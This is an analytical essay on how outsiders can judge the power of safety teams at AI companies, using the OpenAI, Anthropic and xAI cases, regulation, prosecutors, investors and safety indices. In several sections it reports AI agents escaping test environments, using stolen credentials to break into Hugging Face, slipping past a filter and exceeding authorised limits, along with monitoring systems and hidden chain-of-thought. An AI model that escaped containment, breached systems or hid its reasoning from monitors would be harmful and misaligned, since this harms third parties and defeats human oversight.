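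A press report of a closure can be more informative than the closure alone, because journalists often learn of closures from unhappy employees. Suppose that reporters hear about 90% of closures at companies where safety became a lower priority, because staff there are angry, and 45% of closures at other companies. They would then report 36 of the 40 closures in the first group and nine of the 20 in the second. The probability that safety became a lower priority would be 80% given a reported closure, compared with 67% given any closure.

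Mistaken reports lower the probability. If journalists reported every real closure but also wrongly reported closures at 10% of the companies that had kept their teams, there would be 46 reports from the first group and 28 from the second, and the probability would fall to 62%. This kind of allowance is appropriate for the Preparedness report as long as the company denies it and the newspaper stands by it.

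Errors also last longer in some sources than in others. The OECD monitor's entry of 16 August states as a fact that OpenAI dissolved the team, and CTech's article doesn't mention the denial. A researcher who used such sources to list closures could include a team that may still exist.

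## Whether a team's power tells more than its existence

Even if OpenAI and the Financial Times settled their dispute over the Preparedness team, outsiders wouldn't know whether anyone on it could hold back a model. A team's power is harder to observe than its existence, but it is more closely connected to the firm's conduct, because it affects what the firm does when a worrying result arrives a week before a launch.

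### What a team's power consists of

The most obvious part of a team's power is its decision rights, the formal authority to delay, change or stop a training run or a release. At least five other things affect whether the team can use those rights.

| Element | What it allows | How a company can undercut it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rights | The team can stop a training run or a release | An executive can overrule it without giving reasons |
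| Reporting line | Warnings reach someone who isn't responsible for the launch | The team's boss also runs research or products |
| Its own budget | The team can run tests without asking the people it is checking for chips or staff | Managers can cut the budget every quarter |
| Early access to models | The team finds problems while there is time to fix them | It receives the finished model just before launch |
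| Protection from dismissal | Staff can object without risking their jobs | Managers can give another reason for firing them |
| Freedom to speak to outsiders | Someone independent can check what the team found | Rules on confidential information are broad or unclear |

Suppose a team can block any release but receives each model three days before launch and needs two weeks to test it. It must either block every model, which managers wouldn't tolerate for long, or approve models it hasn't finished testing. A team with early access but no power to make decisions is like the ethics staff who could find problems but had little control over fixing them.

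Companies publish some of their decision rights, and outsiders can often work out who a team reports to, which seemed to matter a great deal at banks. Protection from dismissal is much harder to assess, because outsiders usually learn how strong it was only after a company fires someone.

### Who can stop a release

OpenAI put all its safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group in 2025, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, so this group's powers probably matter more than those of any single team. An appendix to the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists these powers.

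Before a release, the group reviews a report on what the model can do and, if the model is dangerous enough, another on the safeguards. It then recommends whether to go ahead. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and decides whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and provides the resources for carrying out the framework. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, so the group can't hold up a launch by withholding its recommendation.

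The board of directors can reverse leadership's decisions, and a board committee can review them and demand reports. This check works only if directors hear about a disagreement in time. The framework includes a promise to document the group's advice and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. These measures should make it harder for an executive to overrule the group quietly.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends ending leadership's ability to override the group. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the index's reviewers are known for their concern about advanced AI. One could reply that somebody has to make the final decision, and that the chief executive at least answers to the board. The recommendation also wouldn't achieve much alone, because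 a chief executive who disliked the group's vetoes could appoint different members within a year. The group would also need longer terms or someone else to appoint it.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework refers readers back to the same appendix for details of who decides on releases. It also lists who may propose changes to the document itself, including the Head of Preparedness. If that post is vacant, its right to propose changes lapses, but the advisory group, the general counsel and several others have the same right.

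Before it was rewritten in February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its October 2024 version, required the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer to make the final decision together and share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before releasing the model. A second decision-maker is a stronger check than an adviser. But Anthropic gave the officer's post to a co-founder, who would be hard to dismiss and would also have a great deal to gain from the company's success.

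Google DeepMind's rules are the hardest to interpret. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework requires "appropriate" governance bodies to approve the plan for dealing with a dangerous capability, and it lists three councils as examples. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body, if any, could halt a deployment independently of executives, so an outsider can't tell whose objection the executives would have to overrule.

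A team's veto is also only as strong as the rule it enforces. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases because of what competitors might do. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions limit the exception, but OpenAI's leadership decides whether the company has met them.

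### OpenAI before and after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI had a Preparedness team, an advisory group and a published framework, but its agents still attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had lowered the models' guardrails to run a cybersecurity test, according to a letter to the company from the office of Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas (2026). The Associated Press reported that the agents escaped from the test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers for information that would help with the task. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible.

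OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). Much earlier, two employees had e-mailed top executives, worried that nobody was monitoring the newest models properly during testing, according to a New York Times report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures.

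On that account, OpenAI had people who could recognise the danger and reach the top of the company, but couldn't stop a test. OpenAI said in October that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Detecting an attack is easier when a monitor's designers already know what it looked like. Still, the result suggests that the better monitoring the two employees wanted might have prevented the attack.

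OpenAI's Preparedness team had reportedly closed by the time the company delayed the release of its Astra model over cyber risk. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model at that level during development as well as before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said this may be the first time a leading developer has committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

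Eleven days later OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks and covered the company's latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

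In September, OpenAI stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the halt to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a filter and queried an outside chatbot. Reuters then cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

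An outsider who relied on OpenAI's organisation chart would have been misled twice. In June, a few weeks before the attack, the chart would have looked reassuring. In August, the reported closure would have suggested that the company was about to become less careful, but the company held back more than it had in the spring.

The pauses did not all require the same sacrifice, though. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. It began releasing the model on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the delay. Losing four weeks matters in this industry, but it is a modest sacrifice for safeguards on the most dangerous model the company had built. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a larger one. But customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so a company with no interest in safety might have held that model back too.

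### Anthropic's promises and conduct

Anthropic is known for its safety staff, but in February 2026 it dropped its pledge to stop development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. It argued that pausing alone could let less careful developers take the lead. In July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models breached other organisations' systems, as Becker's Hospital Review's *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents* reports. These incidents happened during security tests, as did the attack on Hugging Face.

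Anthropic's many safety researchers did not prevent it from having the same kind of failure as OpenAI. This shows that a company can employ a lot of people to study dangerous models and still set up its own tests badly. It is not good evidence that the researchers were useless, since nobody knows how many incidents a smaller group would have let through.

In August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had responded by pausing some of its riskier training for several weeks and moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Six months earlier, it had given up its promise to pause, so someone who had read only the February rewrite would have had little reason to expect this.

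Moving existing engineers to safety work is a more convincing sign of commitment than hiring new ones, because the company gives up the product work they would have done. In August, an OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to one source in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. But better security also protects trade secrets, and customers will pay for reliability. To judge the move as a sign of safety commitment, an outsider would need to know how many of those engineers were containing dangerous models and how many were keeping out spies and competitors.

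### Internal power or outside pressure

These pauses could mean that safety staff had the power to stop work, or that executives feared Congress, regulators and investors. Executives may also have learned from what happened. A manager who dismissed a warning about monitoring in the spring might take the next one seriously after her company's agents attacked another firm.

Some of the evidence suggests that internal power mattered more than outside pressure. OpenAI's own evaluations produced the finding about Astra, and the company announced it the morning after reaching its conclusion. Outsiders could not have demanded a delay over results they had never seen, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily. Congress also had little leverage over the company. Among the measures under way in August, The Next Web found letters, a request for a briefing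 and a bill with no prospect of passing, but no hearing, subpoena or rule.

But OpenAI was under pressure before the first pause. On 3 August two leaders of a House subcommittee announced that they had asked it for a briefing, according to MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026). A day earlier, the European Commission had gained the power to order a model off the EU market, as The Next Web (2026) notes. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares, and a second attack would have been hard to explain to investors. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names the Hugging Face incident as one of the company's two reasons for slowing down.

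The ignored e-mails are the best evidence against the internal explanation. Before July, employees warned about the monitoring of tests, and nothing changed. After the attack became public, the company paused training, partly to strengthen its monitoring. If safety staff had held enough power all along, the first warning would probably have had some effect. Anthropic also slowed down that summer, although it has different people and rules. When two such different companies do the same thing at about the same time, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as a frightened public or a new generation of models that is harder to contain.

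Some of the pressure came from employees, which blurs the distinction. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter in July calling for slower development. They had influence because they would be hard to replace, whichever team they worked on, so an organisation chart would not show it.

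Outside pressure can also create internal power that lasts. After the attack, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system that alerts safety, security and research staff to likely violations of critical security boundaries. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In the spring, an employee worried about a test had to convince an executive to change it. The new rule makes pausing the default, a shift in the burden of proof much like the one the Columbia investigators wanted at NASA.

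The monitoring also adds an estimated 20% to the computing that the models need while they run. That overhead will last as long as the system does, so OpenAI will have a reason to scale the monitoring back once attention moves elsewhere. The company has told Congress that it wants to automate the shutdowns eventually. Automation would remove the risk of a tired engineer dismissing an alert, but it would also leave most of the power with the people who set the system's thresholds.

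Knowing who proposed each pause, and who argued against it, would help to separate the explanations. The safety staff had power if they proposed the August pause and product executives lost the argument, but probably not if the idea came from the lawyers preparing the share offering. Records of how the 30-minute rule was used would also help, especially how often staff stopped a run that nobody outside knew about and whether an executive restarted it over their objections.

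How a pause ends is just as informative. A company that says beforehand which test results would let it resume has given its safety staff a standard to enforce. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place, which leaves the judgement with the people who want to resume. Outsiders could best tell pressure from the other two explanations by waiting to see whether OpenAI still pauses in a quieter year, though the answer may come too late to be much use.

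### The October dismissals

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. All three worked on safety or alignment, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The case concerns protection from dismissal and freedom to speak to outsiders, the two elements of a team's power that companies publish least about.

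The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps in a chain of thought, which people can read to catch a model misbehaving. The three researchers had been urging companies not to adopt designs that would hide those steps. On 1 September, the news site The Information published a story claiming that Astra used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. About a week later, the company fired them in simultaneous meetings.

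OpenAI had agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, examine what its agents had done in the attack, and METR contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs. OpenAI named Korbak to the team that worked with METR. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026).

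Balesni said he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's e-mail. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and never removed it when she asked, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt specifically denies leaking any to The Information.

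On 8 October the fired safety researchers published a letter to several of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers keep talking openly with outside experts. They also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and that their own outside contacts had taken place "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

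OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express printed in full. They said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that there was "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI later told the Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself. METR declined to comment on the firings.

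Outsiders can't settle who is right. OpenAI's history counts against it. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that in 2024 the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, two researchers on the Superalignment team, for alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner disputed the allegation. OpenAI also hasn't said publicly what information the three mishandled. But it had reason to worry about secrets, because in October federal agents arrested one of its engineers and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. It had also tolerated plain criticism before. A few weeks or months earlier, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

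Balesni offered a less sinister explanation. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that he wrote that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". If so, the firings would show very little about the company's attitude to safety. They could still do a lot of damage, because the people who remain don't know the reason either. A researcher who can't tell which conversation got Korbak fired has to avoid every kind of conversation that might have. Her team could keep its name, its budget and nearly all its members, and outside auditors would still learn less from it.

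Wang worries that employees will now be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on, which would weaken the arrangement OpenAI says it supports. OpenAI has since said it ran a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers assessed its safety systems from inside. METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share. Anthropic announced in October that METR staff would get "employee-like access" to its systems and offices. It told its employees to share information with them, except in categories such as model design. Anthropic therefore withholds the kind of secret OpenAI was trying to protect, but its staff have a rule about what they can share.

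On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Casar wrote to Sam Altman about the firings. They asked him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, and to keep the pause on OpenAI's most capable models until there is independent oversight, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They also asked what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal, with answers due by 13 November. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter had left out the employees' warnings about monitoring, so a new reply may also leave questions unanswered.

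OpenAI says it agrees with the three researchers' recommendations. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (thezvi) argues that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it, and that only a signal that required a sacrifice or was otherwise credible could undo the firings' effect on its staff. A good place to start would be the letter's request for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. If OpenAI published such rules, its staff would know what they could say to an auditor, and outsiders could compare the rules with the company's reasons the next time it fired someone for talking to one.

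## How regulators, investors and independent raters test the signal

Prosecutors and some regulators can make a company hand over its budgets, e-mails and minutes, so they can check whether a safety team has any power. OpenAI, for example, can leave questions in a letter from Congress unanswered, but it can't ignore a subpoena. Investors and independent raters mostly have to rely on what the company publishes.

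### What prosecutors ask

When an employee of a large American company breaks the law, the company often cites its compliance department as evidence that it tried to prevent this. Prosecutors then have to decide whether the department did anything. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) sets out three main questions for them: whether the programme is well designed, whether it has enough resources and power to function effectively, and whether it works in practice.

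The second question is the closest to the dispute about AI safety teams. The department adopted the present wording in June 2020, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Quick Compliance Takeaways from DOJ's Recent Guidance Updates* (2020). Before that, prosecutors asked whether the company had implemented its programme effectively. A company might claim to have done so by announcing a policy and training everyone, but the new wording requires prosecutors to look at money and authority as well.

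Prosecutors look for much of their evidence outside the organisation chart. They compare the pay, rank and access of compliance staff with those of staff in other departments, and check who sets compliance staff's bonuses and how many of them have left. They ask whether the company has refused requests for resources and why, and whether it has ever stopped or changed a deal because compliance staff objected.

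These questions would have fit OpenAI's Superalignment team well. A prosecutor could have demanded records of how many of the team's requests for chips OpenAI had refused, instead of relying on anonymous sources.

On the third question, prosecutors look at how the company discovered the misconduct, how quickly it acted and what it changed afterwards. They don't treat the misconduct itself as proof that the programme failed. By that standard, the attack on Hugging Face wouldn't be enough to show that OpenAI's safety procedures failed. The two employees' earlier e-mails about poor monitoring would be stronger evidence, because managers had been warned and went ahead.

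However, prosecutors usually ask these questions only when they suspect a crime, and it is often legal to release an unsafe model. Companies can also read the questions in advance, including the one about private meetings between the head of safety and the directors, so a firm that wants to look good can hold such a meeting every quarter. It would find it much harder to produce a record of launches it gave up.

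A company can save a lot of money if prosecutors judge its compliance programme effective. National Law Review's *DOJ Issues New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) describes rules from March 2026 that cover nearly all corporate crime. The Justice Department will normally decline to prosecute a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and puts things right, which includes having an effective compliance programme. A company that narrowly misses these conditions can still get 50% to 75% off the lowest fine in the sentencing guidelines. If that fine were $400 million, the company would save $200 million to $300 million. Uncommitted firms want this discount as much as committed ones do, so the policy distinguishes between them only if prosecutors can recognise a sham programme.

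The policy could also discourage safety staff from talking to outsiders. As part of remediation, a company must control how its employees use personal and disappearing messages for business, which prosecutors want because deleting messages destroys evidence. Companies therefore have a legal reason to police Signal chats like the ones that preceded OpenAI's October dismissals, though OpenAI may have had other motives. Under such controls, a researcher may decide that it is safer not to contact an outside expert at all.

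On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for judging compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence", its term for advanced AI (Compliance Week, *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance*, 2026). The guidance covers a bank that uses an AI model as well as the company that built the model. Prosecutors judge a compliance programme mainly after something has gone wrong, so it may be years before anyone knows how strictly they apply the guidance.

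### What AI rules require of a company's structure

AI regulators can act before a crime occurs. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to make specific people responsible for "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. They must assign these responsibilities at every level of the organisation and distinguish between those who own a risk, those who monitor it and those who check that the controls work.

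Signatories also promise these people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Governance rules rarely mention computing power, which the Superalignment team lacked. But the code doesn't specify how much is appropriate, so a company could give its safety researchers 1% of its chips and argue that this is enough. The European Commission can demand documents, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act.

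The code doesn't require a separate safety team. A company could make its product managers responsible for each risk, as supporters of integration would like, as long as it named them and gave them resources. xAI signed the code's safety chapter in 2025. The organisation chart Musk published in February 2026 showed no safety team, but that alone didn't put the company in breach.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the internal governance practices that ensure they follow it. Each company chooses what to promise, with no legal minimum for those practices, and can be penalised for breaking the promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that the fine for a violation can reach $1 million, though it is legally unclear what counts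 as one. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so a single fine would be more of an embarrassment than a financial loss.

Having an official safety role also matters under SB 53, because the law's main whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of a named safety team can easily show that she qualifies, while an engineer at a company that says safety is everyone's job would have to argue that it was part of his. The law protects reports to the authorities and to colleagues who can investigate, but not conversations with outside researchers, so it probably wouldn't have covered the Signal chats.

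OpenAI made more specific promises to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, in return for their agreeing not to oppose its restructuring. A safety committee of the controlling nonprofit's board can order OpenAI to halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. The committee's chair can't sit on the board of the business, though he can observe its meetings. The directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security.

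| Rule | Responsibility for safety | Resources | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | The company assigns it at every level | "Appropriate" staff, money, information and computing power | Fines under the AI Act |
| SB 53 | The company publishes its own arrangements | No minimum | Up to $1 million per violation |
| OpenAI's undertakings | A board committee can halt a release | No figure | Action by the two attorneys general |

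Of the three, only the undertakings give a particular body the power to stop a launch. But the committee depends on OpenAI's staff for information, and a company could leave the committee's powers intact while cutting the teams that run the tests. OpenAI must warn the attorneys general about significant changes to its corporate governance, but moving its head of Preparedness to another job probably wouldn't count.

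### Courts that took the structure as proof

Governance rules are much less useful if enforcers check only that the required offices exist. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), by Lauren Edelman and colleagues, examined whether American judges had made this mistake, using a sample of 1,024 federal court decisions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Some judges merely mentioned an employer's complaints procedure or equal-opportunity policy, and others treated it as relevant to the case. The paper's main concern was a third group, who took the existence of such a structure as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether it worked.

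This kind of deference became more common over the period. Judges were more likely to defer when the employee had little clout, and when the judges had to rule on something they couldn't observe directly, such as an employer's motives. A company's commitment to safety is just as hard to observe. A judge who can't tell a good test for dangerous capabilities from a bad one may be tempted to rely on the fact that a company employs testers.

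The study covers written decisions, and those cases may differ from the many disputes that employers settle. A judge may have examined evidence that she left out of her opinion. A judge who defers may still reach the right result, since some of the structures that Kalev and colleagues studied were associated with real gains. But a judge who gave employers as much credit for diversity training as for a diversity committee would often have rewarded training that didn't work.

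### What investors can learn

Share prices are one way to find out whether investors value a risk-control unit. In an event study, researchers compare how a company's shares moved around an announcement with how they would be expected to move given the rest of the market. In 2008, Mark Beasley, Donald Pagach and Richard Warr published an event study of 120 announcements, made between 1992 and 2003, of the appointment of a senior executive to oversee risk. They found that the average reaction over two days was indistinguishable from zero.

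Reactions varied by company. Outside finance, investors reacted better when a company's earnings had been volatile and worse when it had plenty of cash, perhaps because a company with plenty of cash has less need of a risk officer. The average reaction might also be close to zero because some investors expected the officer to prevent a disaster and others expected lost sales. A rise in the share price would show only that investors expected the appointment to make money. The price might fall if they expected the officer to make the company give up profit to protect other people.

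Share-price reactions have provided practically no usable evidence about AI safety teams. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares while they were building their teams, and OpenAI had none when it closed its own. Google, Microsoft and Meta are publicly traded, but they are too big for the effect of opening or closing a safety team to be visible in their share prices. If a company is worth $2 trillion and its shares typically move by 1.5% a day for unrelated reasons, or $30 billion, closing a safety team would have to change the company's value by about $60 billion to stand out.

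Shareholders can also vote. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, an American federation of unions, proposed that Apple and Netflix report on their use of AI and publish any ethical guidelines for it. The proposals won more than a third of the votes at Apple and more than 40% at Netflix, which is a lot when management is opposed. But these investors were asking for information about how the companies used AI, so their votes aren't evidence of what they thought of safety teams.

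Shareholder votes are harder to interpret at some AI developers because the founders control the outcome. Mark Zuckerberg has around 60% of the votes at Meta. If he opposes a proposal and it gets 20%, about half of the other shareholders' votes were in favour, but the headline will be that shareholders overwhelmingly rejected it.

A prospectus should be more reliable than a company's website, because investors can sue over false or misleading statements in it. But American courts usually dismiss lawsuits over vaguely optimistic statements, which lawyers call "puffery". Anthropic takes little legal risk by describing its corporate form as consistent with its commitment to safety. It would take more risk by stating that 300 people work on safety and that their leader can block any release, because a shareholder could later prove such a statement false. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to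 prefer the vaguer statement, which is less useful to investors.

American rules require a company going public to disclose how many people it employs, but not how many work on safety unless that is material to understanding the business. Reporters and critics who read Anthropic's prospectus wrote about its legal form, its trust and the model it had delayed. An investor would need to know who asked for the delay, and whether that person could do so again, to learn anything from it about safety staff.

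Delaware law also lets investors test a firm's safety oversight by suing its directors. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. After a similar ruling about aircraft safety in 2021, Boeing's directors agreed to a $237.5 million settlement, which their insurers paid. The same law applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both Delaware corporations.

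These cases give directors a strong personal reason to set up a safety committee, so outsiders can infer less from the fact that a company has one. But the shareholders in both cases built their complaints on internal board records, which Delaware law let them demand. Minutes show how often directors discussed safety and what they did about it. At the banks that Aebi and colleagues studied, how often the risk committee met seemed to matter more than whether the bank had one.

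### How the AI Safety Index gathers evidence

Independent raters can't require companies to hand over meeting minutes. For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected public documents, news reports and the results of outside safety tests on nine companies, and e-mailed each company a 35-question survey. Seven experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, using 37 indicators in six groups. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators within a group. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell where the experts disagreed.

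In its survey question about safety teams, the institute asks companies to give each technical team's name and purpose and to distinguish work on current products from research on future systems. It also asks for the number of full-time technical staff, with each person counted only once. If every company answered in full, outsiders could avoid much of the confusion about published headcounts.

Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, disclosed the size of its safety team, reporting ten or more people in a centre that works on immediate product safety. The institute gave it a D− overall, far from the best rating. OpenAI listed eight areas of work, including Preparedness, and named Johannes Heidecke and Mia Glaese as leaders. The institute published this in July 2026, the same month reporters learned that Heidecke was leaving and that OpenAI was reorganising the teams.

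Some of the other answers were more revealing. OpenAI reported that many of its own teams were using its latest model before outside testers had finished checking it. The answer was unflattering, and the institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks before broad internal use. A survey can therefore produce evidence about conduct if the question is specific and the company answers honestly.

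Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, and all five ranked above the four companies that didn't. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, but answering can also improve a company's grade, because taking part is one of the 37 indicators and the answers can provide evidence for others. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer, scored 0.87, so answering could easily have decided their order.

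xAI failed to respond for the first time, fell from fourth place to seventh and got an F. The institute advised it to "build a substantial safety team", having found no evidence of a meaningful one. A missing answer can make a team look smaller than it is, but here former employees had independently described a very small team. The advice would be easy to follow in appearance only. xAI could hire 30 people, announce a department and get credit for it in the next index, while its managers went on ignoring warnings as they had before the Grok scandal.

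The institute also concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It based this on Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, whose leaders' reassuring statements did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. This is a judgement about three companies, not a statistical result, and a company can oppose a law for reasons other than indifference to safety. But it is a problem for the index, which relies heavily on what companies say about themselves. The institute admits that it can't verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

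### What the scores reward

Two other groups of researchers have scored companies using only published documents. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the promises that 16 companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. It divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company one point for each indicator that its own publications showed it had met by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%.

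Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, rated 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best parts of all 12 would have scored 54%.

| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework, overall | Safety framework, governance | AI Safety Index |
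|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 35% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 49% | C+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | 12% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | 25% | Not rated |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 15% | D+ |
| xAI | Not rated | 16% | 16% | F |

OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% are compatible because they come from different tests. Wang and colleagues gave a point for meeting a minimum standard, while Stelling and colleagues compared companies with industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades. A company and its critics can each truthfully quote the score that suits them, but neither percentage measures how safe the company is.

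One of the White House promises was to empower trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues gave a point for this if a company identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection, a chatbot developer, got the point. OpenAI didn't, because its documents described a board committee on safety but no trust and safety team. Yet OpenAI had employed a head of trust and safety until July 2023, so the zero probably reflects a gap in its documents more than a lack of staff. Publishing a page that described the team's powers would have raised OpenAI's score to 87%, even if the team's work stayed the same.

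Inflection's point shows the opposite problem, which is that a document about a powerful team can stay on a website long after most of the people it describes have left. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, nine months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

Some companies also got points for promises that didn't apply to them. Anthropic received all four points for marking AI-made sound and images because its models didn't produce any. Without those indicators, its score would be 77% instead of 80%. The effect on Palantir, a data-analysis company, was larger. The paper gives its score as 37% in one place and 47% in another, a gap of three points out of 30. This matches the three points the detailed results award Palantir by default for protecting a model's internal data.

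Stelling and colleagues gave xAI a governance score of 16%, higher than Meta's or Google DeepMind's, despite its tiny AI safety team. They gave it 50% for risk culture. The researchers rated what each company's framework promised, and they warn that this may not match practice. Anyone who used the governance scores to compare the companies' safety staff would have been badly misled.

They also looked for an executive whose job is to manage risk. The median score was 0%, and only Anthropic did well, with 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Only G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, scored highly for a management risk committee. It came third overall with a framework that SaferAI had helped to write. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so others can check whether they were generous. Still, a company that gets advice from a rater is more likely to use the phrases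 that the rater looks for.

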